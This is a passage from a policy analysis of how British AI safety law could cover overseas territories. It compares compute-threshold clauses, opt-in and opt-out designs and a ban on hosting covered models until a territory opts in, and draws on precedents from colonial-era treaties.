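Pitcairn would have nothing to do. The words "any part" stop a developer from splitting a run between Gibraltar and Norway to keep each half below the limit. Site operators would still need a lower reporting threshold, such as 10^25 operations. The clause wouldn't cover the stolen copy in Anguilla, because running a model isn't training one. As training methods improve, developers will get the same abilities from fewer operations, so ministers would need a power to lower the limit for Britain and the territories together.

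The most protective design forbids the activity until the territory has opted in:

> Nobody may train a covered model, or store a usable copy of one, in a listed territory until an Order in Council made at that territory's request has extended this Act to it.

Delay helps the developer under ordinary opt-in cover, but here it stops the developer from starting. A territory that wanted a data centre would have good reason to ask for the order quickly, and Castor would have reason to help it draft its laws. Territories with no interest in AI could ignore the subject.

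It is harsher than it looks, however, because the ban itself applies without anyone's consent. It would also give London a veto, since officials could hold up a project by delaying the order. Requiring them to decide within three months of a territory's request would help. The definition of a covered model would have to exclude models whose developers have published the weights, or a student in Bermuda could break the law by downloading one. Any site already running when the act passed would need time to comply.

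Suppose Castor plans a training run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations in a territory whose local government has taken no action.

| Design | Can Castor start? | Do the safety duties apply? | What must a territory with no AI projects do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary opt-in | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Automatic, with a dated opt-out | Yes | Yes, from 2029 | Vote before 2029 if it wants to stay out |
| Automatic above a threshold | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
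| No hosting until opted in | No | Not needed yet | Nothing |

A state could combine the threshold clause with the hosting ban. The clause would apply the duties to large training runs from the first day, and the ban would cover only copies of models, where the threshold doesn't help. In most years, neither would require anything of a territory with no AI projects.

Either could also go into a treaty, and the hosting ban would partly meet the objection that Lord Macdonald raised in 1950. Britain could ratify for itself at once and promise that no territory would host covered models until it had joined. It would still have to consult the territories about the ban, but the ban is one short rule, and most of them would give up nothing they now have. Only the territories that wanted a data centre would have to do the slow work of matching their laws to the treaty. The treaty could usefully borrow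 two rules from the slavery convention, a 12-month deadline for seeking a territory's consent and a report if the territory refuses. Australia made a related proposal for the human rights covenant, which would have made colonial powers explain why they had left any territory out. The Greek delegate supported it in the 1950 debate. Under such a rule, Britain would have had to explain 17 times why it had left Gibraltar out of the corruption convention.
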